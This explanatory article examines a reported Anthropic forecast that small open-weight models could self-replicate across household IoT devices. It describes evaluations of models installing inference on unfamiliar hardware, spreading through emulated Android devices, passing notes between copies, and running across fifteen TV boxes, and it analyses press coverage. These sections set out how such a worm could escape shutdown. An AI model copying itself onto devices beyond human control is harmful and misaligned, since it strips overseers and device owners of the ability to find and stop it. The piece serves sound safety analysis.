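# Anthropic's October 2026 forecast that small AI models could self-replicate by the end of 2026

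## What exactly did Anthropic forecast?

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a research post titled *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, who wrote it, work on the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They described experiments with models small enough to run on cheap household electronics, and argued that such models may soon be able to spread from one device to another with nobody directing them. One part of that argument was a forecast for the end of 2026.

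Self-replication is an old worry in AI safety. Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that safety experts see it as a point at which people could lose control of a system. Once copies run on machines the developer does not know about, nobody can easily find them all or switch them off. Anthropic's post drew wide coverage within a day, and much of that coverage attached the date to the wrong part of the argument.

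### The vocabulary

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, so a "9B" model has nine billion. In this forecast, a small model has 30 billion or fewer. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far bigger, and Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion.

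Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, and a small model's weights fit in an ordinary file. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) read Anthropic's post and tried a one-billion-parameter Google model at home, which was 768 megabytes when compressed. The model is open-weight, meaning that Google lets anyone download its weights, and no company controls where the downloaded copies run.

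A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it to produce output, a process called inference. The computer needs enough memory to hold the weights while it works. The output is text, which can affect a device only if something else acts on it. In Saxton's experiment, the model had a list of three household devices and one command for setting the brightness of a light. When asked to switch on a garage light that was not on the list, it wrote a plausible command to do so. Nothing happened, because Saxton had not connected the model to any switches.

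The harness is the software that makes such connections. It gives the model tools, passes on its commands and returns the results. A model copied to a new device without a harness could write a plan for reaching the next device but could not carry it out.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone having to click on or install anything. Worms that infect internet-of-things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday appliances with an internet connection, have existed for years. Mirai, which spread in 2016, is the usual example. Zhou and Freeman had in mind smart ovens and TV boxes from little-known brands. Their "weight-based replicator" would be a worm that carries a model's weights with it, or downloads them again from a public site, and then runs the model on the device it has just taken over. They argue that, unlike conventional malware, it could work out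 how to operate an unfamiliar device.

*Autonomous replication* is the term most open to misunderstanding. People copy model files all the time. Saxton's model was on that small computer because Saxton put it there, and it left when Saxton removed it. Zhou and Freeman mean "a model deploying and propagating itself without human control", so the model has to do the work. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of 201 test tasks, divide that work into four areas:

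- acquiring resources, such as computing power
- getting the weights out of wherever their owner keeps them
- setting up a working copy on another computer
- staying there

(For an open-weight model the weights are already public, so most of the difficulty in the second area disappears.)

The copy must also be able to continue replicating. One RepliBench task, which the UK's AI Security Institute calls "Recursive Replication", tests whether an agent can put copies of itself on a network of machines and whether a copy can then do the same. That is close to what Zhou and Freeman call end-to-end replication, which covers every step from finding a new device to having a working copy there that can continue the process. The Institute cautions that success on all the component tasks would not guarantee success at the whole, and this applies to end-to-end replication too. For example, if a model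 has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently of the others, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time.

Self-replication here means that a model copies itself, not that it makes itself more capable. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the copying that Anthropic tested from self-improvement.

### Three claims in two paragraphs

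The post opens with a summary of two short paragraphs, and these contain three separate claims about the future.

The summary begins with the broadest forecast. Zhou and Freeman think it may take only months for small models to become "capable enough to self-replicate" across commercial IoT devices, meaning real products of the sort people have at home. They say only that this "may" happen, and they give the timing loosely in "months" rather than as a calendar date.

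The next paragraph gives the date but has a different subject. The authors report that a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and stronger models can already replicate end to end in their "simplified evaluations". They then forecast that if small models "improve at their historical rate", they will "match this capability level by the end of this year", meaning GLM-5.2's performance in those simplified tests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, treated it as a threshold for open-weight models that act as agents, carrying out tasks through tools. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, on a network where the devices had an open port that required no login.

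The last claim concerns the worm itself: "Small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after." It gives no date beyond "soon after" the year-end milestone, so it also depends on the trend continuing. Taken literally, that means some time in 2027, unless small models reach the milestone early.

A small model that matches a larger one at self-replication matters because it might be able to run on the devices it spreads to. According to The Dispute Index, GLM-5.2 directed the copying in Anthropic's test from a separate server, because the emulated devices were too small to run it. A model with the same skill and 30 billion parameters or fewer might not need that server, since the team had already got a 26-billion-parameter model running, very slowly, across 15 TV boxes. The year-end claim is that a small model will have the skill, and the "soon after" claim is that such a model will run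 on the devices it copies itself to.

One of these claims can therefore be true while another is false. If a developer released a 27-billion-parameter model in mid-December that did as well as GLM-5.2 on the eight emulated devices, the dated forecast would be correct, even if nobody had shown that the model could get into a password-protected TV box and no worm existed. A replicator could also appear without the dated forecast coming true, for instance if someone gave a weaker model a much better harness.

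The forecast is best read as a real expectation with a wide margin, which loses credibility if the year ends with small models still well short. The Dispute Index describes the authors as expecting the match if small models keep to their historical rate, while calling the date a rough estimate. Taken literally, that "if" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because a miss on 31 December would only show that small models had not kept to that rate. This reading is probably too strict, since every extrapolation assumes that its trend will continue.

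All three claims concern what models will be able to do, not whether an outbreak will happen. Predicting an outbreak would also require assuming that somebody builds and releases such a worm, or that a model starts one unprompted, and that enough devices are vulnerable to it. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman's description of the position in October: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Still, they did not treat the prospect as remote. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make systems harder to spread through and also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

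Anthropic revised the post about five hours after publishing it, but did not change the forecast. The edits to the opening summary were cosmetic, such as replacing "evals" with "evaluations".

### How news reports worded the date

To report the dated forecast accurately, journalists had to include both its condition (that small models keep improving as they have) and the level of capability it described (GLM-5.2's performance in simplified tests). Few reports did so throughout.

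The most influential version was probably the Reuters wire story, which other outlets reprinted. KSL ran it in full as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. The technology site Ars Technica published its own report, and Slashdot quoted a long passage from it in *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). Of the news stories, Stanciuc's *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (The Next Web, 2026) was the closest to the original, at least in the text below its subheading.

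| Report | What happens, and when | Condition | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSL (Reuters) | small models "would be able to autonomously replicate by the end of this year" | kept | dropped |
| ABC News | they "might be able to autonomously replicate by the end of this year" | dropped | dropped |
| Nolan (Fortune), near the top | Anthropic expects the gap to full replication to close by the end of the year | dropped | dropped |
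| Nolan (Fortune), further down | a small model "could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026" | implied, by describing the trend | kept |
| Stanciuc (The Next Web), subheading | "self-spreading AI could arrive this year" | dropped | dropped |
| Stanciuc (The Next Web), body | small models "could reach this level by the end of the year" | kept | kept |
| Slashdot (Ars Technica) | small models "may be able to autonomously self-replicate" by next year | dropped | dropped |

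Several of the versions without the "if" use "might", "may" or "could" instead. These words show that the writer is unsure, but not what the forecast depends on. With the condition included, readers know to watch whether new small models keep improving as fast as earlier ones did.

Omitting the capability level seems more serious. To "match GLM-5.2 in a simplified test" is far short of being able to "autonomously replicate", and most of the dispute between the critics and the authors is about that gap. Reuters wrote that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year, "with small weight-based replicators following suit soon after". It is hard to see what the replicators would add if the models could already replicate on their own. The original makes sense because its year-end milestone is a test result and the worm is a further step. The Reuters wording, which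 ABC News shares almost exactly, also turns "may be possible" into something that will happen, which is about as close as any of these reports came to predicting an outbreak.

The same story also contains a smaller error about what small models can do today. Zhou and Freeman wrote that they can complete "many of the individual steps". Reuters wrote that they could complete "the many steps needed for replication", which means all of them, although it added in the next line that they struggled with the full sequence. The subheading of The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) shortens this further, to the claim that models under 30 billion parameters "could replicate" but had trouble completing the process.

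News coverage also distorted the undated claim. The German news agency dpa-AFX opened *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) by saying that models could be "only months away from autonomously replicating across internet-connected devices". It left out the words "capable enough to", so the sentence describes models replicating rather than being able to replicate.

Journalists are only partly to blame for the confusion. "This capability level" only makes sense with the sentence before it, which contains the word "simplified", and a reporter summarising quickly could easily miss the connection. Anthropic's title, "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", gives no date, doesn't mention small models, and on its own reads as a statement about the present. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, criticised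 the title in a post on X that Nolan quotes, writing that the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline". That is a fair complaint about the title, but it has less force against the dated forecast, in which Anthropic predicted only that small models would match a result GLM-5.2 had already achieved under the same easy conditions.

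## Why did the forecast concern small models rather than frontier models?

Zhou and Freeman made their forecast about small models mainly because of where such models can run. A frontier model needs a data centre, whose owner can turn the machines off, but a small model can run on equipment that people buy for their homes. Frontier models are still better than small ones at almost every skill that self-replication requires. Recent worries about AI models escaping human control have mostly been about frontier models, and Nolan gives OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos as examples.

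### Who can switch a copy off

The developer of a closed frontier model keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers exchange text with the model over the internet, so the developer can monitor how they use it, close an account or shut the whole model down. If somebody stole the weights, or the model itself got them out, the copy would still need a lot of expensive processors in a data centre, and the company running the data centre could find the copy and cut it off.

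The developer of a small open-weight model has no such control, because it cannot see what a downloaded copy does or recall it. According to Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*, Google released its Gemma 4 models under a standard open-source licence, which lets other sites host copies. If Google took the models off its own site, existing copies would still work.

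The scenario in the forecast requires a model that is both small and open-weight. GLM-5.2 is open-weight but too large for household devices. Nobody could recall its copies, but each one needs a powerful server that its owner can switch off. If the model were small but closed, someone would first have to steal the weights.

According to the security engineer Henry (2026) in *Relative Deterrence*, Zhou and Freeman divide the threats into small replicators on IoT devices, big ones in data centres, and "API thieves", which would presumably use stolen access to a model that a company hosts. The company can stop an API thief by cancelling the access, and a data-centre operator can shut down a replicator on its machines. But a replicator on IoT devices would run in thousands of homes at once, and each household could unplug only its own devices.

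### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model's weights take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. Developers often release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and at that precision the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes up 52 GB. That fits in the 80 GB of memory on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor that Slashdot prices at $20,000, but it is far too big for a TV box.

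Quantisation makes the model smaller by rounding the weights. With 16 bits, a number can take any of 65,536 values. With 4 bits it can take only 16, so the software stores each weight as one of 16 steps on a scale that it shares with its neighbours. The rounding costs the model some accuracy, usually not much at 4 bits, and it cuts the memory to a quarter:

26 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 13 GB

The same sum for a model of 5 trillion parameters, Nolan's figure for some frontier models, gives 2,500 GB, or 2.5 terabytes.

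| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 4 GB boxes needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, smallest text model in Saxton's test | 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 3, next size up | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | 1 |
| The 9B model in Anthropic's hardware test | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 2 |
| Gemma 4 on the TV boxes | 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | 4 |
| Largest "small" model in the forecast | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 4 |
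| A frontier model of the size Nolan reports | 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 625 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that all of a machine's memory is available for the weights. The operating system and the model's record of the text it is working on also need memory. Quantised files also tend to keep some of their numbers at higher precision. Saxton's one-billion-parameter file was 768 MB at a nominal 4 bits, about 50% larger than the calculation predicts.

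A model's size affects how easily it can be moved as well as run. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, a 13 GB model takes about 17 minutes to transfer and a 2,500 GB model takes more than two days. The larger model would then fill 32 H100s, which would cost $640,000 at Slashdot's price. Few places have that much idle hardware, and those that do tend to have staff who monitor it.

Only a year before Anthropic's post, the size of language models in general looked like an obstacle to self-replication. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed a malware prototype from the security company Dreadnode that co-opted AI systems already present on a device. Clark thought self-replicating AI malware might eventually become possible, but that language models were so large and needed so much computing power that it would have to rely on AI systems already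 on the machines it entered. Such a worm can only use devices where somebody else has installed a model. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a worm could carry its own model.

### Fifteen TV boxes

They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each, $825 in all. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to run the model Gemma4-26B-A4B, so they ran one copy across all 15 boxes, with two of its layers on each.

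A language model processes text by passing it through a stack of layers in order. The first box did the calculations for its two layers and sent the result to the second box, which did the next two, and so on. Each box sends the next a fairly short list of numbers, so the weights can stay where they are. When the fifteenth box finished, the model had produced one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the process started again for the next token. Монахова's Russian news report, *Anthropic применила технологию Яндекса при изучении ИИ-угроз*, traces the approach to Petals, an earlier system from researchers at Yandex for sharing one model among many computers.

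At 4 bits, each box holds a little under 1 GB of the weights, which leaves plenty of room for Android. Four boxes could in theory hold all the weights, but each would then hold 3.25 GB, leaving about 0.75 GB for Android and everything else.

The choice of model also helped. Gemma4-26B-A4B is a "mixture of experts", meaning that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to Slashdot, 3.8 billion of the model's 26 billion parameters are active for each token, which is why its name includes "A4B" (about 4 billion active). This design reduces calculation, which a cheap processor does slowly. The boxes still need enough memory for all 26 billion parameters, because the next token may need different experts. Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter "dense" version uses all its weights for every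 token, so it would need about eight times as much calculation.

Even with this saving, the 15 boxes produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 English words, would take about 43 minutes, and the boxes could produce about 34,000 tokens a day.

That would be tolerable for a single answer, but an agent taking over an unfamiliar device has to write a command, read the output, work out what went wrong and try again, perhaps dozens of times. Henry reports that Zhou and Freeman estimate a full set-up on the TV boxes would take 28 to 150 hours.

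Nothing replicated in this demonstration. *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* (林, 2026), a report from Taiwan, explains that the researchers bought, connected and set up the TV boxes themselves. A separate test on emulated devices covered finding a new device, getting control of it and installing a model there. The TV boxes showed only that hardware this cheap can run a 26-billion-parameter model under favorable conditions. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real replicator would usually have to link boxes in different homes over the internet. Messages between the boxes would then take longer, and owners would sometimes unplug them.

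Splitting a model this way works much less well for a frontier model. Each box in the demonstration took about 0.17 seconds to process its part of a token. If 625 boxes each took that long, one token would take 107 seconds and the 1,000-token answer about 30 hours. The chain would also keep breaking. If each box were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together about 86% of the time, and all 625 about 0.2% of the time. Spare copies of each part would help but would require hundreds more boxes.

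### One small model on one small computer

Saxton's experiment with household lights gives a rough idea of what a single cheap device can do. Saxton used a single-board computer that cost less than a tank of petrol and had 4 GB of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's TV boxes. It kept running part of the house during the test. Saxton installed the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an older Google model family, quantized to 4 bits.

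The model processed prompts at about 37 tokens a second and generated text at about 13. The generation speed was about 33 times that of the 15 boxes, so the 1,000-token answer would take 77 seconds. Memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB, and the board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees without slowing down.

Saxton wrote the scoring rules before the run and gave the model six prompts with eight checks in total. The model passed six of the checks. It followed three plain rules about how to word an answer, and when told to dim a light to "about a third", it correctly put 33 in the command. But it also wrapped that command in extra markup, which the instructions forbade. Its more serious mistake was writing a command for a garage light that wasn't on the list of devices, because the prompt contained both the list and an instruction to refuse anything else. Saxton concluded that a separate program has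 to check a small model's commands against the devices that exist.

This was one evening's work on one board, with a model far below the 30 billion parameters in the forecast, but it shows how little memory such a device has for a better model. Saxton had the four-billion-parameter version ready and thought it would probably have passed the garage check. The software estimated that it needed 3.6 GB, nearly double the minimum for its weights, but the board had only 3 GB free.

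A replicator on hardware like this therefore has to choose between a model that fits on one device, which is quick but makes elementary mistakes, and a better model spread over many devices, which is slower.

### Millions of insecure devices

To spread a model over many devices, a worm must first get into them. It probably could, because ordinary malware already has. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control), infected more than two million devices. Stanciuc reports that most were off-brand Android TV boxes, the same sort that Anthropic bought. Running a model on them doesn't require complete control either. Henry quotes Zhou and Freeman's remark that weight-based replicators "don't need root privileges" (full administrative rights over the device), because inference can run as an ordinary program.

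Such devices have had some protection because human attackers have limited time and pass over a television that would take a week to break into. Henry counted 52 devices on a home router and supposed that no attacker would bother with any of them. Henry argues that AI agents remove this protection, since an agent does not get bored and needs almost no extra resources to attack another target. Zhou and Freeman write more cautiously that lightweight agents may be "much more willing than human attackers" to put in the effort.

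The claim about cost is doubtful for the slow hardware in the demonstration. At 43 minutes per 1,000 tokens, each failed attempt on a hard-to-infect device would tie up 15 boxes for hours, and a replicator would grow faster by moving on to an easier one. So Henry's argument applies better to a fast agent in a data centre than to a worm running on TV boxes. Still, with two million easy targets on record, a slow replicator might not need the harder ones for quite some time.

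### The case for worrying about larger models

Larger models are much better at the skills that replication requires, so the forecast's focus on small models doesn't mean they are more dangerous in general. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in an earlier experiment, success on the complete sequence rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step.

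Data-centre processors are also far more valuable targets than TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman call them "a clear, high-value target" for this kind of malware, and say only that such expensive hardware isn't "strictly necessary". They estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million hacked devices, would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, which are worth $800,000 at Slashdot's price. Anyone who only wanted computing power would do better to break into one badly guarded cluster. The advantage of household devices is that malware is so hard to remove from them, which matters most when someone is likely to try, whether a person or a model controls the malware.

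A large model could also direct small ones, as GLM-5.2 did in the spreading test. 林 points out that the directing model must be able to handle software faults and decide what to do next, while the target device must have enough memory for the model it receives. But as long as the directing model runs on a server, somebody can find that server and switch it off. Removing that weakness would require a model that can both direct the spread and run on the target devices.

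In October, no model was both skilled enough to do the whole job and small enough to run on the devices. Henry reports that Zhou and Freeman call the minimum size for a capable model the capability floor and the maximum size the devices can run the size ceiling, and say the two do not yet intersect. Better hardware could raise the ceiling, but only as fast as people replace their TV boxes. The floor drops whenever a developer releases a more skilled small model, even if nobody buys a new device.

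## What could small models already do, and where did they fail?

In October, small models could do most of the separate tasks involved in replication, but they could not complete the whole sequence in one run. The evidence comes from four evaluations. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and whether models could spread across a network of emulated Android devices. They also tested whether notes from an earlier copy or advice from a much stronger model could help a small model that was stuck.

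爱范儿's *AI学会「寄生繁殖」了，Anthropic 用 15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists the researchers' four stages of replication: finding a target on the network, gaining control of it, getting inference running on it, and spreading from there. 爱范儿 calls the third stage the most underrated and says it demands the most intelligence from the model. Three of the four evaluations tested only that stage.

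### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

A model's weights are the same on every device, but the software that runs them has to suit the processor, operating system, drivers and amount of memory. Whoever installs it must choose a program that supports that combination, find compatible versions of its components, and deal with any errors that occur on that machine. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists common problems: the wrong version of Python, a graphics driver that doesn't match, too little memory, and components that fail to compile.

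A conventional worm's programmer has to solve these problems in advance for each kind of device, and the worm fails on devices the programmer did not plan for. When an attempt fails, a language model can read the error message and try something else. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know how far a small model would get.

They tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on nine types of hardware. Its task was to install Llama3.1-8B, a slightly smaller model from Meta, and get it answering requests. It succeeded on eight. The hardware included the Jetson Nano (a small Nvidia board for hobbyists and robot builders), a Mac, and a PC with an RTX 4090, an expensive gaming graphics card.

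That is an impressive range for a model of this size, but the result covers only one stage. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the research, stresses that getting inference running on different machines does not show that the model could break into them or spread by itself.

Qwen3.5-9B also installed Llama 3.1 rather than a copy of itself. This probably matters little, since the two are about the same size, though installing itself might be somewhat harder for a small model than installing Llama. Almost all inference software supports Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, while a newer model may need recent software that an old device often can't run.

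The job is long as well as fiddly. The estimate of 28 to 150 hours for one set-up at the speed of the TV boxes combines two ranges from 虎嗅网, 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. These are calculations from the boxes' measured speed and the amount of computing the task needs, not timings of a real run. At 0.39 tokens a second, a model that spent 71 to 150 hours only generating text would produce about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which is as long as a novel. A mistake anywhere in that text could spoil the installation unless the model notices and repairs it.

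### Spreading across eight emulated devices

Only the network test covered the full cycle. The researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each running an emulator of Android 15, and planted a worm on the first. For each of the other seven devices, the worm had to complete five steps:

1. find the device on the network
2. enter it, through a port that the researchers had left unlocked
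3. copy over the weights and the harness
4. get Llama3.1-8B running there
5. once the installation had passed a check, start a new copy of the worm to carry on from that device

With GLM-5.2 making the decisions, the worm reached all eight devices in four trials out of five. In the remaining trial it reached seven. Leaving out the first device, which the researchers had infected themselves, GLM-5.2 got a working installation on 34 of the 35 devices it had to reach. (A caption in 爱范儿 refers to replication on a cluster of 17 machines, so the team may have tried a larger network too, but the reported trial counts are for eight.)

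The devices ended up with Llama3.1-8B, while GLM-5.2 stayed on its server. A perfect run therefore left a working model on each of eight devices, but that model could not repeat the process. The test could not show what would happen if each newly installed model had to take over the job.

Nolan reports that small models handled individual steps but "couldn't string them together", and 华尔街见闻 says they broke down repeatedly over the long sequence. Neither gives a score, so it's unclear how close small models came to GLM-5.2's level. These descriptions would fit a model that usually reached five or six devices, which would be close to that level, but also one that never got a second copy going, which would be far below it.

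The press accounts are just as vague about the "stronger models" that Zhou and Freeman say have the same ability but do not name in their summary. The Dispute Index reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to finish the cycle, so the others were presumably closed models. Their exact scores may not matter much, because in a test of five trials even a perfect model could beat GLM-5.2 by only one complete run. The test can identify models that are able to finish the cycle, but it can hardly rank them. Speed might be a better way to rank them. 新智元's *Anthropic惊人预警* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that GLM-5.2 was both faster and more reliable than Qwen3.5-9B at the set-up stage.

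In the network test, small models had trouble keeping a long task on track. They may also lack hacking skills, but that can't explain their failure. The Reuters story, which the Deccan Chronicle also ran, describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed, and an unlocked port made the second step of the network test almost effortless. Small models still did not finish.

### Why a model can pass the steps and fail the whole

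Even small error rates compound over a long job. If errors are independent and a model gets only one try at each of the five steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time makes a working copy 59% of the time.

It must do this seven times to fill the network. If each copy makes the next one, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.59⁷, or about 2.5%. If each step in making a copy were 99% reliable, that chance would be about 70%.

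| Success at each step | Success at one copy | Success at a chain of seven copies | Average number of devices added before the chain breaks or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 77% | 17% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 95% | 70% | 5.8 |
| 99.4% | 97% | 81% | 6.2 |

The last row is roughly what it would take to match GLM-5.2's four complete runs in five.

In a test of single steps, a model that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time would look rather similar, because both pass nearly everything. On the network, the 90% model almost never finishes, while the 99% model usually does. Results on individual steps therefore make it easy to overrate small models. But the small models' failure in October is also weaker evidence about December than it seems, because raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step, which might look like an ordinary upgrade, would turn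 a model that fails five times out of six into one that succeeds more often than not.

Real runs differ from this calculation, mainly because an agent can try again. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, and can notice a failure and make a second, independent try, both tries fail only 1% of the time. One retry per step therefore moves the model from the first row of the table to the third.

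A retry only helps if the model detects the error and then tries something different. Small models are often poor at both. Saxton's model, for example, gave no sign of detecting its mistake about the garage light. In Anthropic's network test, the check before step five should have caught installations that did not work, but it could not provide a better approach for the second attempt.

Errors are also not independent in practice. All eight devices ran the same emulator, so a method that worked on one would probably work on the rest, and a misunderstanding would probably cause failures on all of them. In the extreme case, a model either understands the emulator or doesn't. If it had a 59% chance of understanding it, it would fill the whole network 59% of the time rather than 2.5%. Any actual model presumably falls somewhere in between, so the table underestimates how often a model would fill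 a network of identical devices.

The two main tests measured rather different abilities. GLM-5.2 had to solve one installation problem and then repeat the solution. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve nine different installation problems but never had to spread. Neither test required a model to spread while solving different installation problems, as a worm moving through people's homes would have to.

### Notes for the next copy

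In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman used a harness called Memento. When a Qwen3.5-9B agent failed at a set-up or reached a dead end, the harness started a new instance of the same model and gave it what the previous one had left behind. According to 爱范儿, this was code, the environment (the partly installed software) and short notes on what the earlier instance had tried and what had failed.

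They continued this for six generations. The first generation, which inherited nothing, succeeded in 45% of its attempts to get inference running. Later generations succeeded in 61% to 84% of theirs. The weights were the same throughout, so the gain came entirely from what one instance passed to the next.

A likely explanation is that a model has no memory of a job apart from the text it is currently processing. After many failed attempts, that text is full of error messages and abandoned plans, which can lead a small model to repeat itself. A new instance starts with a short list of what didn't work and can try other approaches.

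If so, one thing small models lack is a way to keep track of a long job, and someone can supply that from outside the model. The capability floor may therefore drop when somebody writes a better harness for an existing small model, as well as when a developer releases a better small model.

The 45% figure can be reconciled with the success on eight of nine hardware types if Qwen3.5-9B had several tries at each type and needed only one success. At 45% per try, three independent tries would produce at least one success 83% of the time. The hardware may also have differed, since 华尔街见闻 describes the notes experiment as using unfamiliar IoT devices. Either way, "8 of 9" is best read as how many kinds of machine the model can handle at all, and 45% as how often it succeeds on a given attempt without help.

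Even the improved rates are low for a model that has to succeed repeatedly. If finding, entering and copying always worked, and each device got one set-up attempt, a 45% success rate at set-up would mean that all seven installations in Anthropic's network succeeded 0.4% of the time. At 61% the figure would be 3%, and at 84% about 30%. GLM-5.2 completed all seven in four trials out of five. However, a worm outside the laboratory wouldn't need to reach every device.

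Several reports gave only the highest success rate. Nolan wrote that success rose to "as high as 84%", which is accurate but easy to misread as the final rate. That figure was the best of five later generations, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. The lowest of the five, 61%, is a safer guide to how much notes can help, and it was still 16 percentage points above the starting rate.

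A more serious doubt is how much of the gain would carry over to new devices. A successor that inherits the environment on the same machine starts with some of the installation already done. When a worm moves to a new device, the half-installed software stays behind, and only the notes and code can go with it. A note about a driver on one brand of TV box may be useless or even misleading on another. 华尔街见闻 compares the experiment to Lamarckian evolution, the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and imagines a population of worms improving with each device it infects. That would require lessons from one kind of device to help on others, and copies in different homes would need some way to share them. Six generations of one model working on set-up tasks can't establish either.

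A fairer test would compare the later generations with new instances that inherited nothing, and with instances that inherited the notes but not the environment. If the instances with only the notes did nearly as well as the later generations, the evidence that a worm could learn as it spreads would be much stronger.

### Advice from a stronger model

When Qwen3.5-9B ran into difficulty, Zhou and Freeman also let it put questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable Anthropic model. This brought no measurable gain. 华尔街见闻 explains that the small model often could not work out what to ask.

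This result is probably the most informative about what small models lack. If Qwen3.5-9B had lacked only facts, such as which version of a package suits a certain chip, an expert could have supplied them. But a model needs a rough idea of what is wrong before it can ask for the right fact. To get one, it has to find the one relevant line in a long error log and recognize that the earlier messages don't matter. A model that is bad at this kind of diagnosis asks questions that even an excellent adviser can't answer usefully.

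It would also explain why notes helped when advice did not. Recording that an approach crashed doesn't require understanding why it crashed, and the next copy can then avoid that approach. Notes therefore let a small model make slow progress by elimination.

The adviser, Opus 4.8, seems to have depended on what the small model sent it. It would very likely have done better if it could have read the logs or typed the commands itself, which is roughly the role GLM-5.2 had in the network test. So the result is evidence against the threat from a weak model that asks a strong one for help, but not against the threat from a strong model that controls weak copies.

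A finding of "no measurable gain" also depends on how many attempts the researchers measured. If there were 20 attempts with the adviser and 20 without, a 45% success rate would mean nine successes, and a real improvement to 60% would typically mean twelve. A gap of three could easily be chance, so an experiment of that size would probably miss the improvement. It would be much less likely to miss a large effect, like the best of the results with notes.

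The adviser failed and the notes worked, which is not especially reassuring for someone worried about replicators. A worm can carry notes with it in a small text file, but it could lose access to a hosted model that it relied on for advice.

### What five trials and nine devices can establish

Four of the five runs filled the network, a success rate of 80%, but with so few runs the true rate could be very different. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 28% to 99%. If the true rate were only 28%, about one in every 40 such experiments would still have at least four successes in five runs.

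GLM-5.2 looks a little better if reaching seven devices counts as success. The near miss then counts, so the score becomes five out of five, with an interval from 48% to 100%. The 35 installation attempts, 34 of which succeeded, were repetitions of one task on identical devices, so they should not be treated as 35 separate pieces of evidence.

For the hardware test, eight successes in nine give a confidence interval of about 52% to 99.7%. This calculation assumes that the nine types were a random sample of the devices a worm might encounter, which is almost certainly false because the researchers chose them. The three types named in press accounts are all machines on which people commonly run AI models, with plenty of instructions online and in a model's training data. An off-brand TV box with an obscure chip and no documentation could be much harder, and the confidence interval doesn't account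 for that.

The failures are uncertain too. If a small model also had five trials and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 52%, which overlaps with the range for GLM-5.2. The two models would still probably differ, because if they were equally good, a gap as large as four successes to none would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. But five failed runs would suggest only that small models don't do this reliably, not that they can't do it.

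Such small samples would also make it hard to check whether a small model had matched GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. A model that fills the network half the time would get at least four complete runs out of five in 19% of experiments. If researchers tested five such models, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one appeared to match GLM-5.2 by luck. But 40 complete runs in 50 would narrow the interval to between 66% and 90%, enough to tell a model at GLM-5.2's apparent level from one that succeeds half the time.

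## How did Anthropic arrive at the end of 2026?

Nolan reports that Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small, freely available models had improved, then extended that trend to estimate when one could match GLM-5.2. According to 华尔街见闻, the target is GLM-5.2's current level and does not rise as larger models improve.

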